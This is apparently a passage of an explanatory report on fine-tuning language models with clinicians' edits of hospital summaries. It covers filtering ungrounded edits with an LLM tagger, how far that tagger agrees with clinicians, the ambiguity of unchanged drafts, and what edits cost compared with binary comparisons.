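The model trained on filtered edits still produced more unsupported text in total than the untrained Qwen, because its summaries were twice as long. If claims are spread evenly through a summary, the untrained Qwen wrote about 11 unsupported words per patient (10% of 109 words). It wrote about 69 after training on all the edits and 26 after training on the filtered ones. Whether a more complete summary justifies the extra unsupported text depends on how easily the clinician can spot the errors.

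Nurse practitioners also compared summaries from trained and untrained models for ten patients. In eight of the ten cases, they found that the records supported the untrained model's summary better than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. When they compared the untrained model with the model trained on grounded edits, they preferred the untrained model's summary in one case and the trained model's in three, and rated the other six equal.

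Factual support also fell when Jeong and colleagues trained the models on the clinicians' own summaries. Any text by someone who knows more than the model, edited or not, can teach it to invent details. The advantage of edits is that a developer can compare the two versions and check everything the person added.

### How reliable the filter is

GPT-5.5 did the tagging that made the filtering possible. It read the draft, the edited version and the patient's records, broke the edits into single changes with one reason each, and classified every change. The researchers tested it by comparing its answers with clinicians' judgements.

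| Question about an edit | Tagger disagreed with clinicians | Clinicians were unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Do the patient's records support it? | 20–25% | 63–65% |
| Does it change the medical content? | 25% (6 of 24) | 84% |
| Would most clinicians make it, or is it a personal preference? | 48% (12 of 25) | 64% |

The first row comes from 150 edits for each of the three models. Some of that disagreement may not come from tagger errors, since clinicians often disagreed with one another about whether the records supported a claim. In a filter, wrongly undoing a grounded edit discards a useful correction, while missing an ungrounded one leaves an invented fact in the training data.

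For Qwen, undoing the last quarter of the flagged edits accounted for over 40% of the total recovery in accuracy. A filter that catches only three quarters of ungrounded edits would still help but would probably leave much of the harm in place.

GPT-5.5 was also classifying edits it had made itself, an advantage it wouldn't have in a real product. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the tagging and filtering instead, Qwen's accuracy recovered to only 2.85. The two taggers agreed on whether to keep or undo an edit about 82% of the time. Filtering helped with both, but the GPT-5.5 result probably overstates how well it would work on edits by real clinicians.

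### Personal style and unchanged drafts

The researchers also tried undoing edits that looked like personal preferences, such as a choice of bullet points or abbreviations. GPT-5.5 classified about 30% of the simulated edits this way. With these edits also undone, Qwen and Llama made fewer unsupported claims but matched the clinicians' summaries less well. The nurse practitioners judged five of ten summaries better supported than the untrained model's and four worse. The tagger recognised personal preferences little better than chance, so this filter probably discarded many useful corrections.

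Yao and colleagues raise the same problem with their users' edits. They suggest using corrections of errors to improve the model for everyone, and personal preferences to adapt it to one user. A single edit often doesn't show whether the user was correcting an error or expressing a preference. A developer who knows who made each edit can tell more by checking whether many users make the same change or one user makes it repeatedly. With seven doctors in the training data, one doctor's habits could easily be mistaken for a general rule.

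A draft that a user leaves unchanged is also ambiguous, because the user may have approved it or may not have read it closely. Suppose 30% of drafts contain an error, and users correct the error in 60% of those and change nothing else. They leave 82% of drafts unchanged, and about one in seven of these still contains an error. If users correct only 20% of the errors, about one in four of the unchanged drafts contains an error. Training on unchanged drafts as if users had approved them would reinforce those errors.

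The same uncertainty applies to unchanged words within an edited draft. Yao and colleagues use a loss that reinforces every word the user kept, assuming that the user checked it. Paid annotators can remove this doubt by stating their approval, as the *HelpSteer3* annotators did when they called a response "perfectly helpful". A product's developer could ask experts to review a sample of unchanged drafts and estimate how many errors users miss.

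Jeong and colleagues trained on one type of medical document, and suggest building similar datasets for fields such as law and science. Ungrounded edits are likely wherever users know more than their assistant. For example, someone may edit an email to add a meeting time they learned from a phone call, and a programmer may change a setting because of a failure that the code doesn't record. By contrast, paid editors for *HelpSteer3* lengthened answers to coding prompts by 782 characters on average. The researchers think the editors added comments, explanations and code for unusual cases, most of which a model could work out from the prompt.

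### The cost of an edit

Edits by paid annotators are expensive. *HelpSteer3* needed at least three people to write feedback on each response and another to edit it. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that correcting segments, as in *RLHF-V*, costs more than labelling whole responses and is hard to extend to large and varied datasets. Filtering users' edits also takes work, because the tagger has to check each change against everything the model was given.

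The extra time for an edit depends on how long the annotator needs to judge the text. Comparing two video clips took people a few seconds in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, and writing a correction would have taken far longer. The nurse practitioners who compared hospital summaries spent 30 hours on 90 comparisons, or 20 minutes per comparison. They probably spent most of that time reading the patient's records, which an editor would also have to do. Once an expert has found an unsupported claim, deleting it takes little extra time.

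None of these studies compares edits with binary comparisons at equal cost. Yao and colleagues tested different losses on the same edits, and Jeong and colleagues tested different filters. *RLHF-V* comes closest, reporting that a model trained on 200 corrections hallucinated about as rarely as one trained on 2,200 binary comparisons. Taken at face value, this result makes corrections more cost-effective if one correction costs less than 11 comparisons.

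That figure is uncertain because the comparisons came from another project, LLaVA-RLHF, and the two datasets may differ in quality for reasons unrelated to the type of feedback. A fair test would give two groups of annotators the same prompts and the same number of paid hours. One group would compare responses and the other would correct them, and the researchers would train the same model on each dataset.
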